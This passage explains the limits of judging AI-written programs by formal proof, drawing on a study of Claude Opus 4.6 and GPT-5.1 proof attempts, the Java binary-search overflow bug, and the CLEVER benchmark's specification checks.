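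The drawback of requiring a proof is that the evaluation then measures skill at proving theorems as well as at programming. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write programs for two benchmarks with a total of 342 tasks. For each program that passed the tests, each model then had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and up to 50 to prove it wrong. Of the 382 programs that passed, the models proved 66 correct and none wrong, and left 316 undecided. Many of the undecided programs may well be correct, but an evaluator who insisted on a proof would have failed them all. Newer models may be able to prove more programs correct or wrong.

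A proof also guarantees only that the program matches the formal statement, and the statement can be wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues cite a famous fault in the binary search routine of Java's standard library as one that a specification catches and tests miss. The routine computed a midpoint as (lo + hi)/2, and for very large arrays the sum exceeded the largest number the machine could store. The fault survived for nearly a decade. A specification catches it only if it describes the machine's limited integers. In ordinary mathematics the sum of two integers is always another integer, so a proof based on unlimited integers would have certified the faulty routine.

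Some benchmarks address this by also checking the formal statement. CLEVER, for example, has the model turn an English description into a formal specification and prove it equivalent to one that the benchmark's makers wrote. This would catch a model that misread the description, but not a mistake that the makers and the model both made, such as treating integers as unlimited. To catch a shared mistake, someone who knows what the program is for has to read the formal statement and check it against cases whose answers they already know.
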